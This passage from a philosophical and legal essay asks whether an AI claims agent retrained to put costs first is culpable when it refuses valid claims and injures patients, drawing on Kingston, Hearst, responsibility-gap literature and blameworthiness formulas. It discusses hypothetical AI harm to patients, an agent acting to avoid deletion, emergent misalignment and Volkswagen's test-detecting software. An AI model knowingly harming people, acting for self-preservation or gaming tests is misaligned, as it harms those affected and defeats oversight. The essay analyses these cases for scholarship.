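The leading English case is *R v Kingston*. A man named Penn planned to blackmail Barry Kingston, who was sexually attracted to boys. Penn drugged a 15-year-old boy unconscious, then photographed and recorded himself and Kingston abusing the boy. Kingston said that Penn had secretly drugged him too, that he would not have abused the boy otherwise, and that he remembered nothing. According to the European Commission of Human Rights' *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the trial judge told the jury to acquit Kingston if, because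 of the drug, he might not have intended the assault. The judge said that if Kingston did intend it, the drug made no difference, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". The jury could therefore convict him without deciding whether Penn had drugged him. It convicted him by ten votes to two, and he received five years in prison.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. It held that if a secretly administered drug makes a man lose his self-control and form an intent he would not otherwise have formed, the law should clear him "because the operative fault was not his". A defender of Sally or the claims agent would make almost the same argument. A year later the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously rejected this argument.

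Lord Mustill gave the reasons, which Tan (1994) summarized in *The Independent*'s *Law Report*. He accepted that people are instinctively reluctant to punish someone for an act that ultimately resulted from an event outside his control. But he thought the Court of Appeal had misunderstood the phrase "guilty mind", which refers to the mental state in the definition of a crime, not to moral guilt. A man who intends an indecent assault has the guilty mind for that crime even if he is not to blame for forming the intention.

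Mustill also declined to create a new defence. He noted that English courts did not excuse people for irresistible impulses that arose entirely inside them, although such people might be no more at fault than Kingston. Under a new defence, juries would have to hear evidence about defendants' personalities and the effects of many different drugs, and defendants could easily claim falsely that their drinks had been spiked. He thought a judge could take proper account of the drug when sentencing.

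The argument about impulses resembles the hard-liners' argument that nobody chooses their inborn temperament. It shows only that courts should treat the two kinds of impulse alike, which they could also do by excusing both. The argument about sentencing implies that a secretly drugged man may deserve less blame. But it does not help a defendant whose crime carries a fixed sentence, as murder does in England, and a conviction is itself a form of blame.

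Kingston was quite different from Sally because, by his own account, the drug released a desire he already had. Under the Lords' reasoning, Sally would still be convicted, since she intended to kill. Crown Prosecution Service guidance states that involuntary intoxication is no defence if the defendant formed the guilty mind "despite or because of the intoxication". By the same reasoning, an intent produced by retraining still counts as intent. The claims agent knew that its refusal would probably injure the patient and meant to refuse, so its retraining could at most reduce its sentence.

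### The brainwashing defence

American lawyers have debated a similar defence since the Korean War. Chinese forces captured Richard Tenneson, an American who had volunteered to fight, and used abuse and rewards to turn him into such a committed communist that he refused to go home. Robinson argues that Tenneson might have had a defence for anything he did during the abuse, but not for what he did later, when nobody was threatening him and no doctor would have found anything wrong with his mind. Yet many Americans saw prisoners like him as victims. When the Army put some of them on trial, the protests were so fierce that prosecutors sometimes carried guns to court. The Justice Department later declined to prosecute such cases. Time magazine reported that military tribunals had acquitted some prisoners who claimed brainwashing, but that the plea had not succeeded in a federal court.

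In *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind*, Delgado (1978) proposed a defence for "coercively persuaded" defendants. A brainwashed person may have the intent that a crime requires, but Delgado argued that this intent is not the person's own, because the captors imposed it. In Delgado's account, which Emory (2010) draws on in *Losing Your Head in the Washer*, the captors isolate and exhaust their victim, assert their authority, and use guilt and group pressure until the victim gives up old beliefs for theirs.

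Dressler (1979), in *Professor Delgado's Brainwashing Defense*, replied that a brainwashing defence would excuse both too many people and too few. As Ferzan summarizes the argument in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered*, being indoctrinated into caring about the environment should not clear a man of killing polluters. And if people are excused because a desire came from outside them, there is no good reason to excuse only victims of captors, because poverty and childhood abuse also give people desires that lead to crime. Every desire has causes, so having a cause cannot be an excuse. Dressler was more sympathetic to reducing the penalty.

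This is a good answer to a defence that depends only on where a desire came from, but a weaker one to historicists such as Mele, who require much more. The environmentalist may still know that killing is wrong and be able to stop himself, and a poor childhood does not suddenly replace values that someone already lives by.

Robinson's proposed defence includes further requirements of this kind. It comes partly from a study in which law students ranked indoctrinated offenders by how blameworthy they seemed, and it asks five questions:

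1. Was the defendant indoctrinated?
2. Should the defendant have resisted the indoctrination?
3. Did the indoctrination cause the crime?
4. Should the defendant have returned to his or her old values before committing it?
5. Should the defendant have resisted committing it despite the indoctrination?

The claims agent has a strong case on the first three, since it could not have resisted its training and the training led to the refusal. The other two depend on whether it had any chance to question its new priorities and how strongly they favoured refusing this claim. Robinson had earlier answered the worry about deprived backgrounds in much the same way. A deprived background would not excuse someone by itself, but it could if it forced on him values that drove him towards the crime and that he could not reasonably have been expected to resist.

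*Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination in Moral and Legal Philosophy* (Tiffany 2022) argues that no new category of defence is needed. On this account, indoctrinated people are at least partly excused if they do not know their actions are wrong and coercion or manipulation denied them a fair chance to know. *Should American Criminal Law Recognize Coercive Indoctrination as a Mitigating Factor?* (Levy 2026) objects that most such offenders did know their actions were wrong. Levy would instead reduce their blame, because the implanted beliefs compete with what they know about morality and the law. The claims agent might have Tiffany's excuse if retraining destroyed its knowledge that injuring patients to save money is wrong, but Levy's plea fits better if it still knew this and cared more about costs.

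### Hearst and Malvo

The debate between Delgado and Dressler was largely about Patricia Hearst, a 19-year-old heiress. In February 1974 a small revolutionary group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped her and kept her blindfolded in a closet. By April she had taken the name Tania and helped the group rob a bank. In May she fired a gun outside a shop to free two members of the group. She recorded a message mocking the idea that anyone had brainwashed her, and after her arrest in 1975 she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla".

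Hearst's lawyers argued that she had acted under duress. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their laws, excuses someone who commits a crime because of unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. Most American courts also require an immediate threat. A defence expert, whom Tiffany quotes, testified that Hearst had to be accepted by the group or be killed. Prosecutors replied with her recordings and letters, and pointed out that she had kept a memento from a man she accused of raping her. The memento proves little, since hostages sometimes become attached to their captors. The jury convicted her, and she received a seven-year sentence. President Carter commuted it after she had spent less than two years in custody, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

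Duress is a poor defence for someone whose values were altered, because she is doing what she now wants to do, not acting against her own values because of a threat. Evidence that Hearst had really converted to her captors' cause therefore damaged her defence, even though Delgado thought such a change should excuse her. Emory also notes that in brainwashing cases the threats usually come at the start and the crimes later. The verdict shows that the jury did not believe Hearst acted from fear, but it does not show whether the jury would have excused a genuine convert.

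Nobody threatened the claims agent. Even if it had refused the claim to avoid deletion, a firm that deletes its own software does not use unlawful force against a person.

It is also unclear whether anyone replaced Hearst's values by bypassing her judgment. Ferzan reports that Jeffrey Toobin, the historian of the case, thinks the group persuaded her. Ferzan compares her with Angela DeAngelis, a head cheerleader from New Jersey who drifted into radical politics through student theatre and joined the same group. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thought Hearst should have had a defence because she had no fair chance to fit her new beliefs into her character or reject them. On that view, DeAngelis's beliefs were more her own than Hearst's because DeAngelis had years to do this.

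Ferzan also asks whether, if Hearst became Tania and then became Hearst again, the woman on trial had committed the crimes at all. Courts assume that someone remains the same person for life. Ferzan suggests that they could instead ask whether the defendant has enough psychological connection with the offender and, separately, whether the traits that led to the crime survive. If the developer restored the claims agent's old parameters before its trial, the agent might pass the first test but fail the second, because it would no longer put costs first.

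Lee Boyd Malvo's lawyers argued insanity instead of duress. Malvo was 17 when he and John Allen Muhammad, an older man he treated as a father, killed ten people in sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. At his trial in Virginia the following year, the defence argued that Muhammad had indoctrinated him until he could not tell right from wrong. The jury convicted him of murder but chose life imprisonment over the death penalty. Tiffany cites observers who suspected that his lawyers never expected the plea to succeed, and used it to tell the jury about his history before it considered the sentence. If the observers were right, the defence used his indoctrination to seek a lighter sentence, which Mustill would have allowed.

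The insanity defense fits altered values better than duress does because it concerns the defendant's condition at the time of the crime, however long ago someone caused it. Under the English *M'Naghten* rule of 1843, which most American states still follow in some form, a disease of the mind must have prevented the defendant from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Emory would treat brainwashing as such a disease and send brainwashed defendants to treatment instead of prison. However, Tenneson was not ill, and Sally presumably knows that murder is wrong but no longer cares.

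The Model Penal Code has a broader test, which excuses a defendant who, because of a mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity either to *appreciate* that the act was wrong or to obey the law. Sally may be unable to appreciate what is wrong with murder, if appreciating it takes more than being able to say that it is wrong. But then Chuck can't either, and a court that wanted to excuse only Sally would have to look at how each of them became that way.

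The claims agent would probably not be excused under the *M'Naghten* test if it knew that refusing was wrong. It might be excused under the Model Penal Code's test if a court treated its fine-tuning as damage and the fine-tuning had destroyed its ability to give proper weight to injuries. A successful insanity plea often leads to compulsory treatment, which for the agent would presumably mean retraining.

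### Tumours, drugs and electrodes

Brain disease can change a person's desires even when no one has manipulated them. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had begun to collect child pornography and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and offered him treatment instead of prison, but the treatment centre expelled him for propositioning people there. Just before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumour in his right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in self-restraint. After surgeons removed it, he completed a treatment programme and went home. When he began secretly collecting pornography again, doctors found that the tumour had grown back, and surgeons removed it again.

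The timing is good evidence that the tumour caused his behaviour, but Dressler's point that causes are not excuses applies to tumours too. The man knew his behaviour was wrong and tried to hide it, so he probably would not qualify as insane under the *M'Naghten* test. His best argument would be that the tumour had taken away his capacity to obey the law, an excuse the Model Penal Code recognizes. His attempts to hide his behaviour suggest that he retained some control, though someone can conceal an urge and still be unable to resist it for long.

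Some drugs for Parkinson's disease have less extreme effects. They imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. In a study of 3,090 patients that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, 17.1 per cent of those taking these drugs had compulsive problems with gambling, sex, shopping or eating, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. This was a survey, not a randomized trial, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

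Suppose one of these patients embezzles money to pay for his gambling. The drug may have given him a craving to gamble, but he also had to plan the theft, and he may have been able to resist stealing. His excuse would be weaker still if his doctor had warned him about the craving and he had hidden it to stay on the drug.

English courts would ask whether the drug prevented him from forming the intent to steal. It did not. The Model Penal Code allows a further defence of involuntary intoxication, which uses the same test of capacity as its insanity defence but does not require a mental disease. The claims agent would therefore have no such defence in England. Under the Model Penal Code, it would have to show that retraining had left it substantially unable to obey the law, not merely less willing.

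Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send small currents into the brain, is more like retraining a model because doctors can reverse its effects. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash after receiving a stimulator. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites, such as the Rolling Stones. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a more serious case in 2004, in which a stimulator relieved a 62-year-old man's Parkinson's disease but made him manic. When the stimulation was reduced, he was mentally competent but bedridden, and in that state he chose to have it turned up again and live in a psychiatric hospital.

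Neither man committed a crime as a result. If the second man had hurt someone while manic, he might have had an insanity defence, but a prosecutor could have replied that the man had accepted the mania while sane. Courts often refuse to excuse people, such as drunk drivers, who knowingly put themselves in a condition where they were likely to offend. The claims agent in the *Agreed* version would face the same reply, provided it knew what the change would do and could have refused it.

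These people's desires and moods changed, but they still chose what to do. The defence of automatism covers people who cannot control their bodies, for example during a seizure. Kenneth Parks drove to the home of his wife's parents and killed her mother. A jury acquitted him because it accepted that he might have been sleepwalking, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. Automatism is the worst fit for altered values, because an altered agent thinks about its options and acts on its decision. The claims agent could use it only if, say, a hardware fault had sent the refusal after the agent had decided to pay.

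### Using an innocent agent

If a manipulated person has a complete defence, the manipulator may be guilty of the crime instead, under a doctrine called innocent agency. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the poison herself. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is accountable for another's conduct if he has the state of mind that the crime requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct.

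The doctrine of innocent agency does not apply if the person who acts is responsible. In 2007 the House of Lords held that someone who supplies heroin to an informed adult is not guilty of manslaughter if the adult freely injects it and dies. Under the rule in *Kingston*, Sally is guilty of murder, so the psychologists who changed her did not act through an innocent agent. They could still be guilty as accomplices if they meant her to kill, so criminal law does not force us to choose between holding Sally responsible and holding the psychologists responsible. If she were innocent, they could be guilty as principals instead.

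A claims agent that cannot be culpable is, strictly speaking, a tool rather than an innocent person. A developer who deliberately uses it to injure patients is guilty without any special doctrine, just as someone who sets a trap is. But if the agent could be culpable and retraining gave it a complete defence, the doctrine of innocent agency would make the developer the principal offender, provided the developer had the guilty mind the crime required. A developer who never imagined that anyone would be hurt would not meet that condition, but might still be guilty of a crime of negligence or have to pay compensation in a civil case.

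### Hallevy's three models

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the law professor Gabriel Hallevy adapted these ideas into three models of how crimes involving AI could lead to convictions:

- *Perpetration through another.* The AI system is an innocent agent, and the guilty party is whoever programmed or used it to commit the crime. Hallevy's example is a programmer who designs a factory robot's software so that the robot will burn the factory down at night.
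- *Natural and probable consequence.* Nobody intended the crime that the system committed, but its programmers or users should have foreseen it. In Hallevy's example, an automatic pilot kills a human pilot who tries to abandon the mission, because it treats him as a threat to its task.
- *Direct liability.* The system itself carries out the prohibited act with the required state of mind, so it is guilty too. Hallevy counts taking in and analysing facts as knowledge, and having an aim and acting to achieve it as intention.

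All three of Hallevy's models could apply to the claims agent. The first fits a developer who retrained it to refuse valid claims and knew that patients would be injured. The second fits a developer who wanted only to save money but should have foreseen the injuries. Under the third, the agent would also be guilty, because it predicted the injury and refused anyway. Hallevy allows the models to apply together, so convicting the agent would not clear the developer.

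The third model is the most controversial because it requires so little that even a chess program has knowledge and intentions. Hallevy correctly answers that most crimes require knowledge or intention, not any particular feeling. But courts can usually assume that an adult defendant understands moral and legal demands, and they excuse some defendants who do not. Prosecutors would have to prove that a machine has this understanding.

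Hallevy also raises the possibility that machines could have their own defences. A malfunctioning program might have one similar to insanity, and a program infected by a virus might have one similar to intoxication. If *Kingston* applied, the intoxication defence would often fail. For example, if a virus made the claims agent rank costs above injuries, its intention to refuse would still be clear.

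### Would punishing an AI system be justified?

Even if a machine could meet the definition of a crime, punishing it might be pointless or unjust. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined this question in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing mainly on harms that would be crimes if a person had caused them but for which no human is criminally to blame. They argued that convicting the AI system in such a case could still do some good, because developers and owners would take more care if they might lose a valuable system, and victims would hear the harm officially condemned.

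One objection to punishing an AI system is that a machine with no guilty mind does not deserve it. Abbott and Sarch replied that courts already convict companies by treating employees' states of mind as the company's, and that some offences do not require a guilty mind. They also suggested that the way a sophisticated system gathers information and makes decisions might show disregard for others' interests. The comparison with companies is weak, though, because a company's guilty mind comes from its employees. If nobody who built or used an AI system was at fault, there is no guilty mind to attribute to it.

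Abbott and Sarch concluded that punishing AI could be justified in principle, but they advised against it because making machines into legal persons that can stand trial would be costly and disruptive. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with broader civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits. The case for punishing the claims agent is even weaker if its developer knew that patients would be injured, because prosecutors could then charge a culpable person.

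Others have been more willing to consider it. In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu argued for holding a robot criminally liable if it can make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to people, and is permitted to act without immediate supervision. The claims agent arguably meets these conditions, though whether it meets the first depends on what counts as making a moral decision. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor asked in 2020 how designers could make an AI system respond to the threat of a penalty. Punishment could then deter the system itself. But a developer who can make the claims agent avoid penalties for refusing valid claims can presumably train it to pay them. The threat would therefore add little unless the developer could not specify in advance which refusals were wrong.

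Abbott and Sarch's point about victims depends partly on what people think punishment would achieve. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. These people doubted that punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved, and they did not want machines to own assets that could be used to pay a fine. Convicting the claims agent might therefore satisfy an injured patient's wish to see something punished, but the patient might also think the court had punished the wrong defendant.

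## How should moral responsibility be divided between the system and its developers?

Criminal courts can convict both the person who commits a crime and the person who arranged it, and neither conviction cancels the other. Moral blame can work the same way, although people often talk as if there were a fixed amount of it, which the developers must take on if the system does not. Whether the claims agent has an excuse depends on how its values changed and what it could do about them. This rarely settles whether its developer is blameworthy, which depends on what the developer did, knew and should have known, and judging the developer rarely settles whether the agent is excused.

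### Blame is not a fixed amount

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt describes an addict who is glad to be addicted and takes his drug willingly. Suppose somebody else deliberately made him an addict. Frankfurt thinks both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, although neither is solely responsible. Similarly, a customer's guilt does not reduce the guilt of the killer he hired. If Frankfurt is right, the claims agent and its developer could each deserve full blame for the same injury.

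Assuming again that the agent has the capacities needed for culpability, the agent, the developer, both or neither may be to blame. If the developer made the agent slightly more reluctant to pay and knew that some patients would suffer, both are to blame. If the developer knowingly overwrote the agent's priorities last week, a historicist would excuse the agent and blame the developer. The agent alone might be to blame if it came to put costs first through its own experience, despite the developer's careful training and monitoring. If careful retraining for a harmless purpose radically changed the agent in a way that nobody could have predicted, a historicist would excuse the agent and have no reason to blame the developer.

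Deery and Nahmias connect the two questions more closely, because on their theory the agent has an excuse only if something else is the causal source of the refusal. But as the pothole example showed, being the causal source is not enough for blame.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should answer but no one fittingly can. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. John Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that when an ordinary machine fails, people trace the fault to its designers, or sometimes its owners, because those people control how it operates. Matthias argued that this makes less sense for a machine that learns, because it can change its own rules while in use. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, retells one of his examples, a lift system that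 learns to keep waiting times short. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually do this well, but cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes a more disturbing example from Sparrow's 2007 work, in which an autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a decision they could neither control nor predict, and his argument about suffering ruled out blaming the machine.

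Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny it in *The risks of autonomous machines*, arguing that the harms machines cause are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, so no blame is left unassigned. They think the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage for a different reason. It argues that systems built to maximize a score cannot bear any responsibility, so using them concentrates responsibility on people. Designers answer for the system's architecture, deployers for where they use it, and operators for checking what it does. This is a sensible list of duties, but the paper seems to assume that someone must be responsible for every harm. Even if a machine cannot be blamed, one still has to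 show that a designer, deployer or operator did something wrong before blaming them.

According to Champagne, Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not worry much about them. In Königs's view, they can arise only when no manufacturer, programmer or operator caused the harm through negligence, recklessness or malice, since anyone who did is clearly to blame. Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. That is right if "gap" means that someone ought to answer for the harm and no one can. But Königs could avoid the contradiction by using the word for any harm that is nobody's fault, such as a death from lightning, which people grieve over without looking for someone to blame.

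In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be no human to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its makers still have a responsibility to respond when it causes harm. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents should apologize, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, they would have misunderstood something about being a parent. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and explains it by "moral entanglement", in which it is uncertain where one agent's agency ends and another's begins. According to *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), Goetze treats entanglement as a matter of degree, with parents more strongly entangled with a toddler than citizens are with a state that has done wrong.

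Goetze's account explains well why even a developer that did everything right should help the injured patient and correct the agent. It does not identify anyone to blame, and Goetze does not claim that it does. There is a danger that a developer at fault will prefer to apologize as a parent would for a child, because such an apology admits no wrongdoing.

Other philosophers think the concept of a responsibility gap treats several problems as one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describe the gap as a set of problems with different causes. Altehenger and colleagues point out that Sparrow was mainly asking who can deserve punishment, while others ask who must explain and justify what happened. A refusal could therefore leave a gap in one sense but not the other.

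Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others: an *epistemic responsibility gap*, in which it is hard to find out who is to blame, and a *control misalignment*, in which the people who ought to have control lack it. The injured patient faces the first if she cannot find out whether the insurer or the developer decided to put costs first. The second exists if only the developer's engineers can change how the agent ranks injuries, when the insurer's doctors should be able to. Both problems have practical remedies, such as keeping better records and giving the doctors more control. Neither concept covers a harm for which everyone knows who did what and still nobody is at fault. Veluwenkamp presumably sees no loss in this, having argued jointly with Hindriks that such harms are blameless.

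### Does deliberate alteration close the gap?

Matthias was worried about machines that change themselves in use, but the overwritten claims agent did not change itself. Its developer chose the new priority, trained the agent until it followed that priority, and kept the power to restore the old parameters. The developer therefore meets the control and knowledge conditions much better than the manufacturer of Matthias's lifts does. Goetze's version of the knowledge condition requires only that the developer should have foreseen injuries, even if it did not.

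The developer can be to blame for harming this patient without having heard of them, because it is enough to foresee the kind of harm. Similarly, someone who removes the railing from a bridge does not need to know who will fall off. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues argued in 2017 that anyone who deploys a machine in full knowledge of the harm it may do is to blame for that harm. Their argument applies to few cases of unplanned learning, where people know much less, but it does apply to a developer that knowingly trains an agent to refuse valid claims.

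Champagne would probably answer that such an agent was never autonomous in his sense. He holds that a robot is truly autonomous only if none of its acts has a causal link to its makers, so if it spontaneously murdered people, it would not matter whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. By that standard, no trained system is autonomous, because training makes some acts more likely than others. A person whose parents influenced her character would not be autonomous either. The kind of gap Champagne describes may be possible, but the claims agent is not an example.

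Deliberately altering a system's values can still leave a gap in responsibility if the change has effects that the developer did not choose. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a developer can alter values on purpose and be surprised by the result. The developer is responsible for the decision to retrain, but whether it is also to blame for the unexpected effects depends on what it could have found out beforehand.

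The developer and the agent are also to blame for different acts. The agent refused a claim, whereas the developer retrained the agent and deployed it, perhaps months earlier. Both can be to blame for the same injury, but neither act is part of the other.

### Measuring degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for how blameworthy someone is for an outcome. It compares what the person did, *a*, with an alternative, *b*:

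*difference* = P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *b*), or zero if this is negative

*degree of blameworthiness* = *difference* × (*N* − *extra cost of b*) / *N*

The extra cost of *b* is how much more it would have cost the person than *a* did, or zero if *b* would have cost less. Whoever makes the calculation chooses *N*, which must be larger than any of the costs. A larger *N* gives costs less weight. If there are several alternatives, the calculation uses the one that produces the highest figure. The cost term is there for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's choice, but few people would blame Bob.

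If we ignore costs for now, and fine-tuning the claims agent raises the chance that an urgent claimant will be injured from 0.02 to 0.30, the developer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If refusing the claim of a particular patient, who is sicker than most, raises the chance of injury from 0.05 to 0.60 compared with approving it, the agent's degree is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The starting figures differ because the developer must act before knowing who will claim, while the agent has read the patient's file.

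Each figure compares one party's act with that party's own alternative, so the two figures need not add up to one. Here they add up to 0.83, which does not leave 0.17 of the blame for someone else to bear. With the figures used earlier to illustrate causal sources, the agent would score 0.90 and the developer 0.72, a total of 1.62. If we decide that the agent has a complete excuse and reduce its figure to zero, the developer's figure does not change.

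Including costs produces a stranger result. Suppose *N* is 100 and the developer would have lost a contract worth 20 by declining to retrain the agent. Its blameworthiness falls to 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224. Suppose also that the retrained agent counts paying this claim as a cost of 50. Its blameworthiness falls by half, to 0.275. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure costs by the agent's own utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, so an agent that hates paying is less blameworthy because it hates paying. In the same way, a miser would be less to blame than a generous man for letting someone starve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of costs partly to whoever builds the model, so we can avoid this result by not counting the insurer's money as a cost to the agent, but we would have to make that moral judgment ourselves.

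An agent would get the same discount whether its developers altered its priorities or it developed them by itself, so the discount is not an excuse for altered values. The formula is structuralist in this respect, because it takes the utility function as given and contains nothing about that function's origin. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also set aside determinism and free will, and assume that agents always have choices.

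The dispute about the excuse therefore arises before the calculation, when someone lists the agent's options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who acts with a gun to his head. If we treat what he did as his only option, he did not intend it, but if we count letting himself be shot as an option, he did. Likewise, someone who thinks retraining left the claims agent unable to approve the claim will list only the refusal and have nothing to compare it with. Someone who thinks the agent was able but unwilling to approve it will list both options and get 0.55.

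### What the developer should have known

The formula would assign too little blame to careless people if it always used their own estimates of the risk. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is unlikely to hit anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning about heart conditions, and a patient with a heart condition takes it and dies. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warning.

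The table applies this to four developers. In each case, retraining raises the actual risk from 0.02 to 0.30. The last two developers wanted only to make the agent bargain harder with hospitals, and believed the risk would rise to 0.03.

| What the developer did | Blameworthiness by its own beliefs | By what it should have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained the agent in order to injure patients | 0.28 | 0.28 |
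| Retrained it to save money and foresaw injuries | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Skipped a test that would have revealed the danger | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Ran every reasonable test and found no danger | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first two developers get the same score because the formula leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had they known their act would not affect it. The second developer would have retrained the agent even if refusals had never hurt anyone, so it did not intend the injuries. The agent did not intend them either, since it would have refused the claim even if the patient had been certain to recover. Most people would blame the first developer more than the second, but the second still accepted injuries to other people in order to save money.

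Philosophers disagree most about the third developer. Goetze contrasts two views of when ignorance is culpable. Michael Zimmerman holds that it must result from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher holds that it need only come from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make the person who they are. A manager who cancels a safety test to meet a deadline, knowing she shouldn't, is culpable on both views. An engineer so absorbed in cost figures that he never thinks about patients may be culpable only on Sher's. Zimmerman's view awkwardly implies that a thoroughly thoughtless developer could be harder to blame than one with occasional scruples. Sher's view seems better here, at least for people whose job includes thinking about the risks.

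The fourth developer is the hardest to blame. Porter (2021) argues that unforeseen harms create the problem for the common-sense view that humans are responsible for what autonomous systems do. But what counts as a reasonable test changes over time. Before 2025, a developer could have said that hardly anyone knew narrow training could make a model worse in unrelated ways. A developer now would have to explain why it didn't check. And if the fourth developer leaves the agent running after it hears about the first injury, it foresees the later ones.

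### Many contributors

The developer is usually a company in which an engineer chooses the training examples, a manager sets the savings target, and a committee approves the release. The insurer may have started the process by asking for lower costs. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue in *Find the Gap* that people in such organizations rarely have roles that make them answerable to those the system harms. Some philosophers would say the claims agent's case involves too many responsible people rather than too few, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with all of them.

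Different people may also have to answer for the same harm in different ways. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) gives the example of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car's safety operator was mainly to blame, but Uber, which owned the car, paid for the accident.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula works badly for groups. In their example, a fishing ground will collapse if more than a few people overfish. Everyone expects the others to overfish, and everyone does. Each person's own catch makes almost no difference, so each gets a very low score, although together they destroyed the fishery. An engineer could also argue that her act made almost no difference if a colleague would have retrained the claims agent in her place. So could a company whose competitor was about to sell a similar agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that someone whose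 act was certain to make no difference scores zero, even a poisoner whose victim would otherwise have been shot, though they point out that people are rarely certain of this. For groups, they suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose score would be close to one, and then dividing the blame among its members, but they have no settled method for dividing it.

They do mention one candidate, which Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other people who would have had to act differently before that person's choice made a difference. Suppose eleven people vote on whether to release the retrained claims agent. If the vote is 6 to 5 in favor, each of the six has a degree of 1, since any one of them could have stopped the release. If it is 11 to 0, each has a degree of 1/6, since five others would have had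 to switch first. The degrees total 6 in the first case and about 1.8 in the second, so again they do not add up to one. The measure also has the odd result that people are less responsible for a bad decision when nobody opposes it.

No way of organizing the decision removes the problem entirely. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied procedures in which group members separately judge options by several criteria. They proved that if such a procedure leaves no responsibility gaps and does not split responsibility for different parts of the outcome among different people, one person must be dictating the result. A developer that wanted one person to answer fully for each release might therefore have to let that person decide alone, which would probably lead to worse decisions.

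Blame is harder to divide when someone other than the original developer alters the system's values. Suppose a developer publishes a well-behaved model, and a contractor retrains it to refuse valid claims. The contractor is the obvious party to blame. Whether the developer shares the blame depends partly on how we describe the harm. If 1,000 firms take the model, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of retraining it in this way, the chance that at least one will do so is about 86 per cent. The developer could easily have foreseen that someone would misuse the model, even though it could hardly have foreseen a particular patient's injury.

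That does not make publishing the model wrong, since withholding it would deprive the other firms of something useful. The developer is more to blame if it could easily have made this kind of retraining harder. It is also more to blame if it knew that harmless fine-tuning tended to make the model callous and did not warn anyone. In that case, a contractor who wanted only lower hospital prices might be less to blame than the developer.

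### Volkswagen and Grok

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software switched on the full pollution controls during a test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio used the case in *AI, Agency and Responsibility* (2019) to distinguish the causal agency of artefacts from the intentional agency of people. The software was essential to the fraud, but the intentions behind it were human.

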